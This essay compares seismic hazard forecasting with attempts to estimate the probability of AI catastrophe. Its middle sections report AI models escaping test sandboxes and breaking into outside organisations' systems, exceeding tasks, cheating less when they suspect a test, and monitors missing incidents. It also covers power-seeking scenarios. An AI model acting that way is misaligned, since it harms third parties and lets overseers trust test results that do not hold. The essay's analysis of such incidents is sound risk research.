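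The researchers then needed to know how long the rocks had been so fragile. Cosmic rays slowly produce a rare form of beryllium in exposed rock, so its concentration shows when neighbouring blocks fell away and left a surface bare. From 31 samples, they estimated that the rocks had stood in their present shape for 21,000 years, give or take 2,400.

Every path through the logic tree implies an annual frequency *q* at which the most fragile rock should topple. The rock's chance of surviving 21,000 years is then e^(−21,000*q*). Rood and colleagues rejected every path that gave the rock less than a 5% chance of survival, or equivalently a toppling frequency above about one in 7,000 a year. This is the rule of three again, with 21,000 years in place of 21,000 forecasts. They gave the remaining paths proportionally more weight and recalculated the hazard.

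| Shaking with a frequency of one in ten thousand a year | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Mean curve | 1.02 *g* | 0.74 *g* |
| 5% quantile | 0.47 *g* | 0.44 *g* |
| 95% quantile | 1.51 *g* | 0.97 *g* |

The mean fell by 27%, and the range between the 5% and 95% quantiles narrowed by 49%. When the researchers varied the rock's age and fragility within plausible limits, the reduction in the mean ranged from 8% to 51%.

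This is impressive evidence for something so rare, but it has limits. The rock mainly tests shaking of 0.34 to 0.64 *g*, which accounts for the middle half of its chance of toppling. It affects the estimate at 0.74 or 1.02 *g* because researchers discard whole curves that are too high in the lower range, but the models still determine the shape of the remaining curves. Standing rocks can also only lower an estimate. A site where the maps greatly underestimate the hazard may have no rocks left to study, and researchers who search many sites will find a few rocks that survived by luck. The geologist Lisa Grant Ludwig suggests in EARTH Magazine's *Balanced boulders in earthquake country highlight interconnected faults* that such rocks may mark places where the ground moves differently from its surroundings.

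The power station's owner, Pacific Gas and Electric, has an interest in a lower hazard estimate. Imperial College London's *Earthquake forecasting clues unearthed in strange precariously balanced rocks* discloses that the company helped to fund the study. Some of the authors also worked for the company. The measurements and the method are open to checking, so these ties aren't a reason to dismiss the result. Imperial College London's *‘Rock recorders’ reveal drastic drop in earthquake hazard forecasts for LA* reports later work in which balanced rocks also contradicted the hazard model for the stretch of the San Andreas fault nearest to Los Angeles, again suggesting a lower hazard.

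### The case against the method

The sharpest critics think none of this justifies the method. Seth Stein, Robert Geller and Mian Liu argued in 2012 that hazard maps often fail, and their most striking example was the 2011 Tohoku earthquake. Official Japanese forecasts had assumed a maximum magnitude of 8.0 for the area, but the earthquake reached 9.0, releasing about 32 times as much energy as an 8.0 would. The seismologist Arthur Frankel published a critical comment in 2013, and the three replied.

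Mulargia and colleagues went further and called for seismologists to abandon the method. They give three arguments. First, its assumptions contradict what seismologists know about earthquakes. Many analyses assume that a fault repeatedly produces much the same "characteristic" earthquake, or that earthquakes occur independently. Real earthquakes cluster, and the longer a region has gone without one, the longer the expected wait for the next. Second, a frequency in past records is a probability only if a random process produced it, and nobody has shown that earthquakes resemble rolls of a die. Third, the method fails in practice, since destructive earthquakes, including Tohoku and the 1988 Spitak earthquake in Armenia, have struck areas that the maps rated as fairly safe.

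Roger Musson, a prominent defender of the method, had written that analysts had applied it successfully in countless studies over 40 years. Mulargia and colleagues are scathing about this claim, and suspect that "successful" only meant that the client or regulator had accepted the study. Critics of logic trees, writing in the conference volume *GNGTS 2017* (2017), trace the practice of turning expert opinions into "probabilities" to a technique for collecting opinions about nuclear war.

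Defenders have answers to much of this. The published reply, *Comments on ‘Why is Probabilistic Seismic Hazard Analysis (PSHA) still used?’* (2018), cites a study of a Japanese fault zone that examined whether reasonable estimates are possible without the characteristic-earthquake model. Clustering is also less of a problem than it seems. If strong shaking always came in pairs, its average frequency could still be one in ten thousand a year, though the chance of at least one exceedance would roughly halve. However, clustering makes it harder to estimate the average from a short record, which is a serious problem. Mulargia and colleagues note that instrumental records are reliable only from about 1960, and that even Italy's long historical catalogue rarely lists more than one significant earthquake in any seismic region.

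Disasters are weaker evidence against the maps than they seem, because looking only at disasters leaves out the places where no earthquake happened. Vanneste and colleagues point out that a large earthquake will often produce shaking well above the mapped level even if the map is right. If a 2,475-year map is right, shaking should exceed the mapped level at 2% of sites in any 50 years, and those sites make the news. The historical comparisons included sites whether or not a disaster had struck, and they found less strong shaking than the maps predicted. Tohoku is still a real failure, because the official forecasts set the maximum magnitude below 9, and a logic tree can't give weight to a possibility that none of its branches contains.

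Someone who treats probabilities as degrees of belief can accept that earthquakes aren't truly random. A seismologist's figures can still be too high or too low compared with what happens. Musson imagined testing a figure by watching a site for 100,000 years, or by watching the same year in 100,000 parallel universes, and proposed computer simulations as the next best thing. The critics rightly call testing by simulation circular, because the simulated earthquakes follow the assumptions in question. Simulations can show that a map follows from its assumptions, but only evidence from the ground can show whether those assumptions are true. Philippe Renault, who managed the Swiss nuclear industry's association, wrote in *Robustness and Stability of PSHA Results* (2017) that scientists accept that testing the results against data is very difficult, if not impossible.

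### Checking the parts

Justifying such a figure seems difficult rather than impossible, because seismologists can check parts of the calculation separately. They can test the magnitude law using frequent small earthquakes. The Italian catalogue that Mulargia and colleagues use starts in 1981 and contains 20,547 earthquakes of magnitude 2.5 or more, with a *b* of 0.99. Extrapolating from that total predicts about 22 earthquakes of magnitude 5.5 or more, and there were 19, so the law holds across a thousandfold range of frequencies. The test isn't fully independent, because the researchers estimated *b* from the same catalogue, but nearly all the earthquakes they used were small.

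Physics limits how far the extrapolation can go. If the law continued in a straight line forever, earthquakes would release an infinite amount of energy, so the line must bend downward at large magnitudes. Worldwide data from 1977 to 2000 begin to fall below it at about magnitude 7.7. Seismologists therefore know that the law overestimates how often the largest earthquakes happen, although a single region's record is usually too short to show where that region's limit lies. Other researchers have calculated physical limits on the shaking itself, but Rood and colleagues say these are too high to help with most structures.

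Seismologists then test the whole calculation against historical reports from many sites for shaking that recurs every few hundred years, and against old rocks for shaking that recurs every tens of thousands. These checks overlap, so a large error in one part of the calculation has a fair chance of showing up.

The final figure is still imprecise. Near Diablo Canyon, even after the rocks had ruled out the highest curves, the 95% quantile for shaking at one in ten thousand a year was 2.2 times the 5% quantile. In the worked example, shaking of 0.5 *g* is about 11 times as frequent as shaking of 1 *g*, so a factor of two uncertainty in the shaking corresponds to roughly a factor of ten in its frequency.

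The nuclear industry itself is wary of relying on estimates for much rarer shaking. *Selection of a Seismic Scenario for an EPZ Boundary Determination* (2024, revised January 2026), from the American trade association the Nuclear Energy Institute (NEI), proposes a way to choose the earthquake used in emergency planning for small new reactors. It uses a cut-off of about one in 33,000 a year, and one of its stated objectives is to avoid relying too much on the "highly uncertain tails" of the hazard curves. To show by the same method that shaking at a site has a frequency below one in a million a year, seismologists would need a rock that had stood there, just as precariously, for about three million years.

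## What could a one-in-a-thousand figure for AI catastrophe rest on?

A seismologist who gives a frequency of one in ten thousand a year can point to counts of small earthquakes, a law that relates them to large ones, and old rocks that haven't fallen over. If Ruth gives AI catastrophe one chance in a thousand, a minister may ask what she can point to. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a forecaster can convince a sceptic only with past frequencies, a model of how the event would come about, or personal judgment, and that all three fail for AI.

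They set a demanding standard because they have public policy in mind. A government that restricts what people may do owes them an explanation, and it can't give one if its forecaster has only a hunch. They don't object to companies using such forecasts privately.

### Past frequencies

Narayanan and Kapoor accept that choosing a reference class always takes some judgment. An insurer's estimate of a driver's risk might vary by 20% depending on which past drivers it looks at, and insurers can tolerate that. For AI, people have tried using the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people as reference classes. Narayanan and Kapoor say we can't learn from any of these whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

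Defenders of AI forecasting reply that governments have to think about many risks that lack a clear reference class. Nuclear weapons have been used in only one war, for example, but nobody concludes that the risk of nuclear escalation is unknowable. On Metaculus, the crowd's probability that Russia would invade Ukraine before 2023 rose from 34% in mid-December 2021 to 70% on 11 February 2022, 13 days before the invasion. This is a good answer to the claim that forecasting unusual events is hopeless, but it gives no reason to trust a figure of one in a thousand for 2100, because 34% and 70% are mid-range probabilities and the question was settled within weeks.

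Even a long record may not help much. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, the blogger titotal uses a dataset of more than 13,000 terrorist attacks over 50 years, in which deadlier attacks become rarer along a neat line. Extending the line to the whole human population gives a three-in-a-billion chance that terrorists cause extinction in the next 50 years, but titotal advises against taking this figure seriously. The data span a thousandfold range of death tolls, and the extrapolation covers another factor of ten million. Over that distance, changing the line's slope by 0.1 changes the answer fivefold, and the slope varied between 1.5 and 3 during the 50 years.

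AI has killed far fewer people than terrorists have, so nobody could draw a comparable line for it. If someone could, titotal expects it would give a very low number. But that number would describe today's AI, and most people who fear extinction are worried about later systems.

### Near misses

Engineers who have few accidents to study can count near misses instead. They look for events in which some of the safeguards failed, estimate the chance that the remaining ones would have failed too, and multiply that by how often such events happen. Suppose a chemical plant has never had a fire but has ten leaks a year, and its engineers think one leak in 500 would catch fire. That implies a fire about once every 50 years. The engineers can count the leaks, but they have to get the one-in-500 figure from tests or judgment.

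AI companies have started to report near misses. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* describes how the disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. By September, it had found four incidents in which Claude, its AI model, broke into the systems of outside organisations during security tests. Claude's instructions said it had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left it connected.

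Anthropic published two more reports in October. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) covers milder cases, such as Claude submitting a sensitive form on a real website or getting around a fee to reach data. *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) covers a test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body. AISI had deliberately given Claude Mythos 5 internet access, without the usual safeguards against hacking. In 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the test and affected real people and organisations.

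These reports include the number of runs or transcripts searched, which makes it possible to calculate rates.

| What the researchers searched | Runs with serious unauthorised actions | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| AISI's security test of Mythos 5 | 9 of 43 | 1 in 5 |
| Anthropic's security tests with possible internet access | 6 of about 141,000 | 1 in 23,500 |
| A much wider set of Anthropic's transcripts | 7 of about 481 million | 1 in 69 million |

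The highest and lowest rates differ by a factor of 14 million. Much of that gap reflects how often the model had both the opportunity and a reason to attack something. A forecaster would need to know how often people will put capable models in such situations, and none of these rates shows that.

The counts may also be too low. Anthropic's first search missed a set of transcripts that contained the fourth incident. Some of its newer monitors would have missed the most worrying incident, because the model's written reasoning led them to treat everything as simulated. AISI says its own monitor for cheating may also miss cases, and treats the results as lower bounds.

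Researchers can replay an AI near miss, which they can't do with one at a chemical plant. In one of the four incidents, an internal research model stopped its attack after identifying the target as real. When Anthropic restarted the model from earlier points in the incident, it usually continued the attack, so the good outcome may have been luck. In a simulated version of another incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time. These experiments measure how often the same situation leads to harmful action, which near-miss analysts usually have to guess. They also suggest that the rates go out of date quickly as new models replace old ones.

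Nobody can replay the steps from an attack on one company to the deaths of billions. In the four incidents, each model worked alone, kept to its assigned task and didn't try to hide what it did. The incidents are therefore good evidence that AI agents can be reckless, but much weaker evidence about whether AI would pursue its own aims against human resistance.

People can also agree about an incident but disagree about how it changes the risk. *Unprecedented Catastrophes Have Non-Canonical Probabilities*, an essay on GreaterWrong, imagines a new model that finds many unknown software flaws. One person raises their estimate of the risk because they conclude that AI is outrunning human control, while another lowers theirs because they expect the scare to lead to regulation. The essay also argues that years without a catastrophe fit high-risk and low-risk theories equally well, so even a thousand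 such years would not show which is right.

That goes too far. Suppose one theory gives a 20% risk by 2100 and the same yearly risk afterwards, and another gives one in a thousand. A thousand safe years would shift the odds between them by a factor of about 20, but ten would shift them by only 3%, so the essay is right about any period that matters to a government today. Ruth and Omar could learn more from incidents by writing down in advance how many of each kind they expect.

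### Rare behaviour in tests

Laboratories can also look for rare behaviour before it causes an incident. Running a model 100,000 times takes a lot of computing power. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) use less to estimate how often a model gives a harmful answer to a particular request. They adjust the model's internal activity to make an unsafe version that often gives harmful answers. They collect answers from this version and weight each one by how much less likely the original model would be to produce it.

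Suppose half of the unsafe version's answers are harmful, and each of those is 5,000 times less likely to come from the original model. The original model's rate is then 0.5/5,000, or one in 10,000. The researchers could estimate rates of about that size from 500 samples. 500 answers from the original model would include an average of 0.05 harmful ones.

They tested the method on 313 harmful requests and five fairly small models, comparing its estimates with ones based on 10,000 ordinary answers to each request. The method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than ordinary sampling for the same accuracy. The ordinary answers also showed that a single try can miss harmful behavior. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests when asked once, but to 74% of them at least once when asked 10,000 times. Rewording a request, even without trying to trick the model, could change the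 rate of harmful answers by several factors of ten.

A laboratory needs forecasts that cover many requests, including ones it hasn't tested. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) estimates the probability of a bad answer for each request in a test set, fits a curve to the highest of these probabilities, and extends it to the far larger number of requests that users will send. This works only if the test set resembles real requests and includes enough of the rare ones that are unusually likely to get a bad answer.

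This is probably the closest thing AI has to the law that relates small earthquakes to large ones. But seismologists can use that law to estimate how often destructive earthquakes happen, whereas these methods only extrapolate from harmful answers to rarer harmful answers, so a forecaster still has to judge how likely a harmful answer is to lead to a catastrophe.

### When the model suspects a test

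Unlike earthquakes, AI models sometimes behave differently when they are being observed. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes tests in which a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered, in 96% of cases, that it might be in an alignment evaluation.

Suppose a model misbehaves once in a thousand runs when it doesn't suspect a test, and never when it does. If it suspects 96% of tests, the laboratory will see misbehaviour about once in 25,000 test runs. Under the rule of three, 3,000 clean runs would normally rule out rates above one in a thousand. But the model would fail to suspect a test in only about 120 of those runs, so they rule out only rates above 2.5% for its behaviour when it doesn't suspect one.

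Real models don't behave as neatly as that, but there is some evidence of the effect. The blogger peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task it could cheat on. The model cheated in 34% of runs, and in 7% after peralice added a line saying the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line barely affected the previous version, Fable 5.1, whose cheating rate went from 57% to 53%. peralice did the work in a couple of days and calls it very tentative.

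Anthropic's audits of Mythos 5.2 suggest that awareness of being tested shaped a substantive choice in 43% of transcripts. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) criticises the company for giving little or no indication of how much the model's behaviour changed, or in which direction. Without that information, nobody can correct the measured rates for this effect.

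The direction isn't obvious, because a model that thinks it is in a simulation may also take more risks. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, found that Mythos 5 often justified its attacks in the AISI incident by reasoning that the victims were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. They recommend treating bad behaviour in tests as important evidence even when the model calls the situation a simulation. That seems right, and it means bad test results should count for more than good ones.

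### Multiplying the steps

Narayanan and Kapoor's second route is to build a model of how the event would happen. They accept that this works for asteroids. Astronomers can extrapolate from the thousands of small impacts they have counted to large ones, and they use data from nuclear tests to help estimate how large an impact would ruin agriculture worldwide. There is no comparable theory for AI. Some researchers estimate the computing power needed for human-level AI by assuming it is about the same as a brain's. Narayanan and Kapoor consider that assumption far weaker than anything in the asteroid calculation, and the estimate doesn't address whether people would lose control of the AI.

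The usual substitute is to divide the path to catastrophe into steps and estimate the probability of each one, given the steps before it. Joe Carlsmith's estimate of about 5% by 2070 came from six such steps. The table shows his probabilities and how the overall estimate changes if someone halves each one or moves each one halfway to 100%.

| Step | Carlsmith | Halved | Halfway to 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
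| Building AI that can plan and act strategically becomes feasible | 65% | 32.5% | 82.5% |
| People have strong incentives to build it | 80% | 40% | 90% |
| Safe versions are much harder to build than unsafe but attractive ones | 40% | 20% | 70% |
| Some systems seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 32.5% | 82.5% |
| Humanity permanently loses power | 40% | 20% | 70% |
| This amounts to an existential catastrophe | 95% | 47.5% | 97.5% |
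| **All six** | **5%** | **0.08%** | **29%** |

The last two totals differ by a factor of more than 350, although few of the individual numbers would look unreasonable in a debate. Halving the probability of every step gives about one in 1,250, close to Ruth's estimate.

The steps do make it easier to see what Ruth and Omar would have to defend. Capable AI agents now exist and companies are spending heavily on them, so someone might reasonably treat the first two steps as settled. Carlsmith's other four steps together give about 10%. Ruth would need to average about 18% on those four to reach one in a thousand. Omar would need to average about 3% to reach a lower figure.

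Multiplying the probabilities of steps also goes wrong when people forget that the steps share causes. titotal gives the example of Nate Silver, who in 2015 gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination. Silver had divided the contest into six stages and given Trump a 50% chance of surviving each. Trump won, and titotal thinks Silver's most likely mistake was ignoring the correlation between stages.

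Suppose Trump was equally likely to be a strong candidate, with a 90% chance of surviving each stage, or a weak one, with a 10% chance. His chance at each stage, judged in advance, averages 50%, and multiplying that across six stages gives 1.6%. But his chance of surviving all six is actually 27%, because a candidate who survives the first stage is probably a strong one. Similarly, if AI turns out to be far more capable than expected, several steps towards catastrophe become likelier at once. Carlsmith's method allows for this in principle, because each probability is conditional on the earlier steps, but people using it have to remember to raise the later probabilities.

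Published estimates disagree about as much as the table would suggest. The philosopher Toby Ord put the chance of existential catastrophe from unaligned AI by 2120 at about 10% (listed in Aird's 2020 database). In response to Ord, James Fodor worked through the considerations for one path to catastrophe and got 0.05%, or one in 2,000. The researcher Rohin Shah then criticised some of Fodor's inputs and offered substantially higher ones. Fodor warned readers not to take the numbers very seriously and said they mainly showed how far he and Shah disagreed. Showing disagreement may be the best use for such models, because a reader can see which step causes it.

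AI companies also publish arguments about the risk from their own models, but these don't always end in a number. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) assessed whether the company's models might act on their own in ways that contribute substantially to a later catastrophe. It concluded that the risk was "very low, but not fully negligible", which Ruth and Omar could both accept.

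### Personal judgment

That leaves personal judgment, which Narayanan and Kapoor call "feelings dressed up as numbers". They think a forecaster who relies on judgment still needs past cases or a theory, but doesn't have to explain which of them the number came from. When they read the explanations from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, they found speculation anyone might produce, such as AI accidentally killing everyone by cooling the planet to make computers run faster.

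Aird quotes the AI researcher Paul Christiano, who estimated that failures to align AI reduce the expected value of the future by about 10%, but said he had made the number up and would give a different one if asked again. Another researcher, Stuart Armstrong, put the chance that humanity would not survive AI at 50%, 40% or 33% in a single interview. Aird also warns that the estimates in the database are probably not independent, because many of the forecasters had seen each other's.

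Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that the estimates are too high on average, because people who believe AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction may be more likely to take up forecasting. They deliberately leave out reasons why the estimates might be too low, arguing that whoever wants to restrict AI has to justify the estimates. That may be a fair rule for a political debate, but it doesn't show whether the estimates are too high or too low.

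Defenders reply that a number is still better than a word such as "negligible", which people interpret differently. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves forecast without a number when they write that restricting AI development is likely to increase the risk.

Numbers also let us catch contradictions. Suppose Omar's total estimate is one in a million, but he says he would raise it to one in a thousand if an AI-run cyberattack shut down a national power grid, and he puts the chance of such an attack at 1%. That path alone contributes one in 100,000, ten times his total, so at least one of his numbers has to change. The sceptics in the study of 22 people pass this test, though this shows only that their numbers are consistent with each other. Evidence that AI could evade shutdown would raise their estimate to 1%, but they gave only a 1% chance of seeing such evidence, so that path contributes one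 in 10,000 to a total of about one in a thousand.

### The chance that the reasoning is wrong

Whichever route Ruth and Omar take, their reasoning could contain a mistake. Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg worked out what follows from this in *Probing the Improbable*. A risk report can only give the probability of a disaster *if its argument is sound*. Writing *X* for the disaster and *A* for the argument being sound, the probability that a government needs is

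P(*X*) = P(*X* | *A*) P(*A*) + P(*X* | not *A*) P(not *A*).

Omar's argument puts the risk of catastrophe at one in a million, and he has already admitted a 1% chance that the argument is flawed. Suppose he now puts the risk at 5% instead of 1% if it is flawed. The case where the argument is sound contributes about 0.000001 to the total, and the case where it is flawed contributes 0.05 × 0.01, or 0.0005. His total is therefore about one in 2,000, nearly all of it from the second case. If Ruth makes the same two assumptions, her estimate rises only from one in a thousand to about one in 670. Their estimates originally differed by a factor of a thousand and now differ by a factor of about three.

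A 1% chance of a serious flaw is modest by the standards of published science. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of papers if every paper got as much scrutiny as those in the top journals. Hospital staff get about 1% to 2% of drug doses wrong, even though lives depend on them.

Even when the calculations are right, an estimate can be wrong because of its model or its theory. The physicists behind the Castle Bravo nuclear test of 1954 had a good theory but a bad model. They expected a yield of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15 because they had ignored a reaction involving one form of lithium. The theory itself can also be incomplete. When Lord Kelvin calculated that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old, nobody yet knew about the heat from radioactivity.

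### Colliders and the Space Shuttle

Ord and colleagues apply the formula to particle colliders. Before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider opened, some people feared that it might create "strange matter" that would convert the whole Earth into more of itself. Physicists replied that cosmic rays cause similar collisions throughout the universe and stars have survived. One influential analysis, which took about 30 steps, put the risk below two in a billion for each year of operation. If each step had a one-in-10,000 chance of containing an error, the chance of at least one error was about 0.3%, more than a million times the calculated risk.

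Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out a flaw in the safety case in 2005, after the collider had been running for five years. The Earth's survival is weaker evidence of safety than it seems, because nobody would be around to observe its destruction. Ord and colleagues rightly count this as evidence that experts can miss a serious gap. But when Tegmark and Bostrom corrected the argument, they got an upper limit on the risk of one in a trillion a year, 2,000 times lower than before, so a flaw in a safety argument doesn't mean that the danger is real.

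The Large Hadron Collider raised a similar fear about black holes. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that the physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke at a conference of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰. No human argument is reliable enough to support an overall probability that low. Mangano's published safety analysis with Steven Giddings makes a better case because it offers further arguments in case the first fails. Black holes should evaporate almost at once. If they don't, they probably can't shed their electric charge, and cosmic rays would then have produced dangerous ones already. If that argument also fails, the survival of very dense stars shows that any black holes would grow too slowly to matter.

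Richard Feynman, who helped investigate the 1986 loss of the Space Shuttle *Challenger*, found that NASA's managers put the chance of losing a Shuttle at about one in 100,000 per flight, while its engineers said about one in 100. NASA lost two Shuttles in 135 flights, or one in 68. If the managers had been right, the chance of two or more losses would have been about one in a million. Allowing a 1% chance that the managers were wrong and the engineers were right would have raised that to about one in 250, roughly 4,000 times higher.

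The Shuttle is a famous example because the confident estimate failed, so it is weak evidence of how often such estimates fail in general. But it does show why doubt about the managers' argument mattered so much. Anyone who rejected that argument could estimate the risk from the record of earlier rockets, which had failed far more often than once in 100,000 launches. There is no comparable record of disasters to use if we set aside the argument that colliders are safe.

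AI lies somewhere between these cases, and people disagree about where. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) compares it to the *Challenger* launch, and points out that the engineers who warned against launching had no large statistical trials either. They had to rely on expert judgment of an uncertain danger, as people do with AI. But they had the record of earlier rockets, and no equivalent record exists for AI.

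### A guess inside the formula

The risk of catastrophe if the argument is flawed is the weakest part of the calculation. Ord and colleagues admit that we have very little idea how large it is, even for colliders. The table shows how much it matters if Omar's argument leads to a risk of one in a million.

| Risk of catastrophe if the argument is flawed | Total with a 1% chance of a flaw | Total with a 10% chance of a flaw |
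|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 in 200 | 1 in 20 |
| 5% | 1 in 2,000 | 1 in 200 |
| 0.1% | 1 in 91,000 | 1 in 9,900 |
| 0.0001% | 1 in a million | 1 in a million |

Choosing a row for AI means deciding how dangerous it would seem without Omar's argument, which is much of what he and Ruth disagree about. Narayanan and Kapoor make a similar objection. A model can't be used to calculate the chance that it is wrong, or the risk if it is, so any forecaster who allows for this ends up guessing.

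The formula therefore can't show that the risk is one in 2,000, but it does show what Omar has to defend. If his argument has a 1% chance of being flawed, the risk if it is flawed must be at most one in 10,000 to add no more than one in a million to the total. He needs a second, independent argument for that limit. Three independent arguments, each with a 10% chance of failing, would be enough to support one in a thousand. For example, AI may never become powerful enough to kill everyone, AI that powerful may stay under control, and people may be able to stop it if it doesn't. Supporting one in a million this way would take three independent arguments that each have only a 1% chance of failing.

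### Confident dismissal and confident alarm

Ord and colleagues point out that extremely high estimates face the same problem. Someone might be 99.9% sure that AI will kill nearly everyone. If there is a 1% chance that their reasoning is flawed, and the risk would be 5% in that case, their estimate falls to about 99%. This raises the chance of survival from one in a thousand to about one in 95.

Estimates in the middle of the range hardly change. The same admissions lower the concerned group's 20% to 19.9%. Someone who says 20% can therefore pass this test easily, even with no better reason for that figure than Omar has for one in a million.

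Larger doubts about the reasoning also change mid-range estimates. Error rates of around 1% come from published science and hospital wards, and arguments about what AI will do by 2100 are surely less reliable than that. If there is a 50% chance that the reasoning behind the 20% is wrong, the estimate can't fall below 10%, even if AI poses no risk in that case. With the same 50% chance of a flaw and a 5% risk if there is one, Omar's one in a million rises to 2.5%, a factor of 25,000. Reducing the 20% to around 2% would require a 90% chance that the reasoning behind it is wrong and a very low risk if it is. Some sceptics do think the case for alarm is that weak.

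The argument limits both confident dismissal and confident alarm, but in practice it mostly affects dismissal, because estimates of one in a million are much further from the middle than most alarmed estimates are. Omar could reply that Ord and colleagues may be wrong too. They considered this and found that their argument matters even if it has only a small chance of being right. If Omar gives it a 10% chance and keeps his 1% and 5%, his estimate still rises to about one in 20,000.

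## Does precaution about AI need a calibrated probability?

Even at one in 20,000, Omar would turn down precautions that Ruth would pay for at one in a thousand, and neither of them can show that their figure is right. How much this matters depends on what the figure does in the argument for precaution, which goes roughly like this:

1. The chance that AI causes a catastrophe by 2100 is at least one in a thousand.
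2. The loss would be vast.
3. Some measure would lower the chance at a tolerable cost.
4. A government should take any measure whose expected benefit is larger than its cost.

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor describe a version of this argument that uses a 1% risk, which they go on to attack. According to the argument, billions of lives are at stake, so the expected harm from even a 1% risk is great enough that governments should spend many times more on preventing it and consider stopping AI development. In *On Single Point Forecasts for Fat-Tailed Variables*, Taleb, Bar-Yam and Cirillo (2020) make a similar case about pandemics without giving a probability. They write that "an existential risk needs to be killed in the egg", while that is still cheap.

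### Finding the break-even probability

Let *p* be the probability of catastrophe, *f* the share of the risk that a measure removes, *L* the loss and *C* the cost. The measure is worth taking when *p* × *f* × *L* is larger than *C*, so the break-even probability is

*p*₀ = *C* / (*f* × *L*).

Suppose a measure costs 0.1% of one year's world output, a little over $100 billion, and cuts the risk of a disaster that would cost 20 years' output by a tenth. Then *p*₀ is 0.001 / (0.1 × 20), or one in 2,000.

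Ruth would take this measure, because her one in a thousand is twice the break-even probability. But if she has overestimated the risk by more than a factor of two, taking the measure is a mistake. Seismologists have far more evidence than she does, and their figures for very rare shaking can still be off by a factor of ten. Omar's original one in a million is 500 times smaller than the break-even probability, so he would be right to refuse even if the true risk were 100 times his estimate. A government therefore needs a well-calibrated figure mainly when it is close to the break-even probability.

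The break-even probability is uncertain because it depends on the other three numbers. The table shows the example with one part changed at a time.

| Change to the example | Break-even probability |
|---|---|
| None | 1 in 2,000 |
| The disaster would cost 90 years' output | 1 in 9,000 |
| Half of the cost comes back as other benefits | 1 in 4,000 |
| The measure has a 60% chance of removing a tenth of the risk and a 40% chance of adding a tenth | 1 in 400 |
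| The measure removes only a hundredth of the risk | 1 in 200 |
| The cost recurs every year until 2100 | 1 in 27 |

Applying HSE's £1 million per death to everyone alive gives roughly the figure in the second row, so 20 years' output is a fairly low value for the loss.

The last row makes the biggest difference. Paying 0.1% of world output every year for 74 years costs 7.4% of a year's output, if we don't discount future costs. The measure is then worth taking only if the risk is above 3.7%. Ruth would refuse it, and so would someone who accepted the 3% median of the tournament's AI experts. The concerned group in the 22-person study, which put the risk at 20%, would still take it.

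A measure may also backfire. Narayanan and Kapoor think that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk. If a measure is as likely to add a tenth of the risk as to remove a tenth, its expected benefit is zero whatever the probability of catastrophe, *p*. A tenfold error in *f*, the fraction of the risk a measure removes, changes the estimated benefit by the same factor as a tenfold error in *p*.

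A commenter on Narayanan and Kapoor's essay pointed out that a forecaster's estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe depends on what people will do to prevent one. For an asteroid, we can estimate the chance of an impact if nobody tries to deflect it. AI has no such baseline, because companies make their systems more controllable as a normal part of making a good product. If Omar says one in a million because he expects governments to regulate AI strictly, his estimate is a poor reason not to regulate it.

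Probabilities can still be useful here, though the reader concluded otherwise. A government can ask Ruth for the probability of catastrophe with the measure and without it. But she might say 0.09% and 0.1%, and nobody could check such a small difference. Even if we could observe many independent worlds, we would need about 500,000 with the measure and 500,000 without it for a 95% chance of seeing fewer catastrophes in the group with the measure.

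### Averaging over orders of magnitude

A minister who has listened to everyone may not want to choose a single figure. Suppose the minister finds three theories of AI equally plausible, and they imply risks of 1 in 100, 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100,000. The arithmetic mean of these risks is 0.37%, or 1 in 272, which is well above the break-even probability of 1 in 2,000. The geometric mean, the cube root of their product, is 0.046%, or 1 in 2,154, which is slightly below the break-even probability.

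Expected value requires the arithmetic mean here. The table shows the measure's benefit under each theory, as a share of one year's world output.

| Risk by 2100 | Expected benefit | Benefit minus cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 2% | 1.9% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.002% | −0.098% |
| **Average** | **0.73%** | **0.63%** |

The same result follows from drawing balls out of urns. Suppose one urn has one red ball in 100, another has one in 1,000 and a third has one in 100,000. If someone picks an urn at random and draws a ball, the chance that it is red is 0.37%. Anyone who bet as if the chance were 0.046% would lose money on average.

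People still disagree about how to combine the three figures when each comes from a different person. *Average probabilities, not log odds* gives the example of two experts who put the same event at 1% and 10%. Averaging the probabilities gives 5.5%, while taking the geometric mean of the odds, a popular alternative, gives 3.2%.

The geometric mean of the odds has a decent track record. On 856 settled Metaculus questions, it had a Brier score of 0.116, against 0.122 for the average probability. But errors in very small probabilities barely affect the Brier score, so the minister can't use this record to decide how to combine estimates of one in 100 and one in 100,000.

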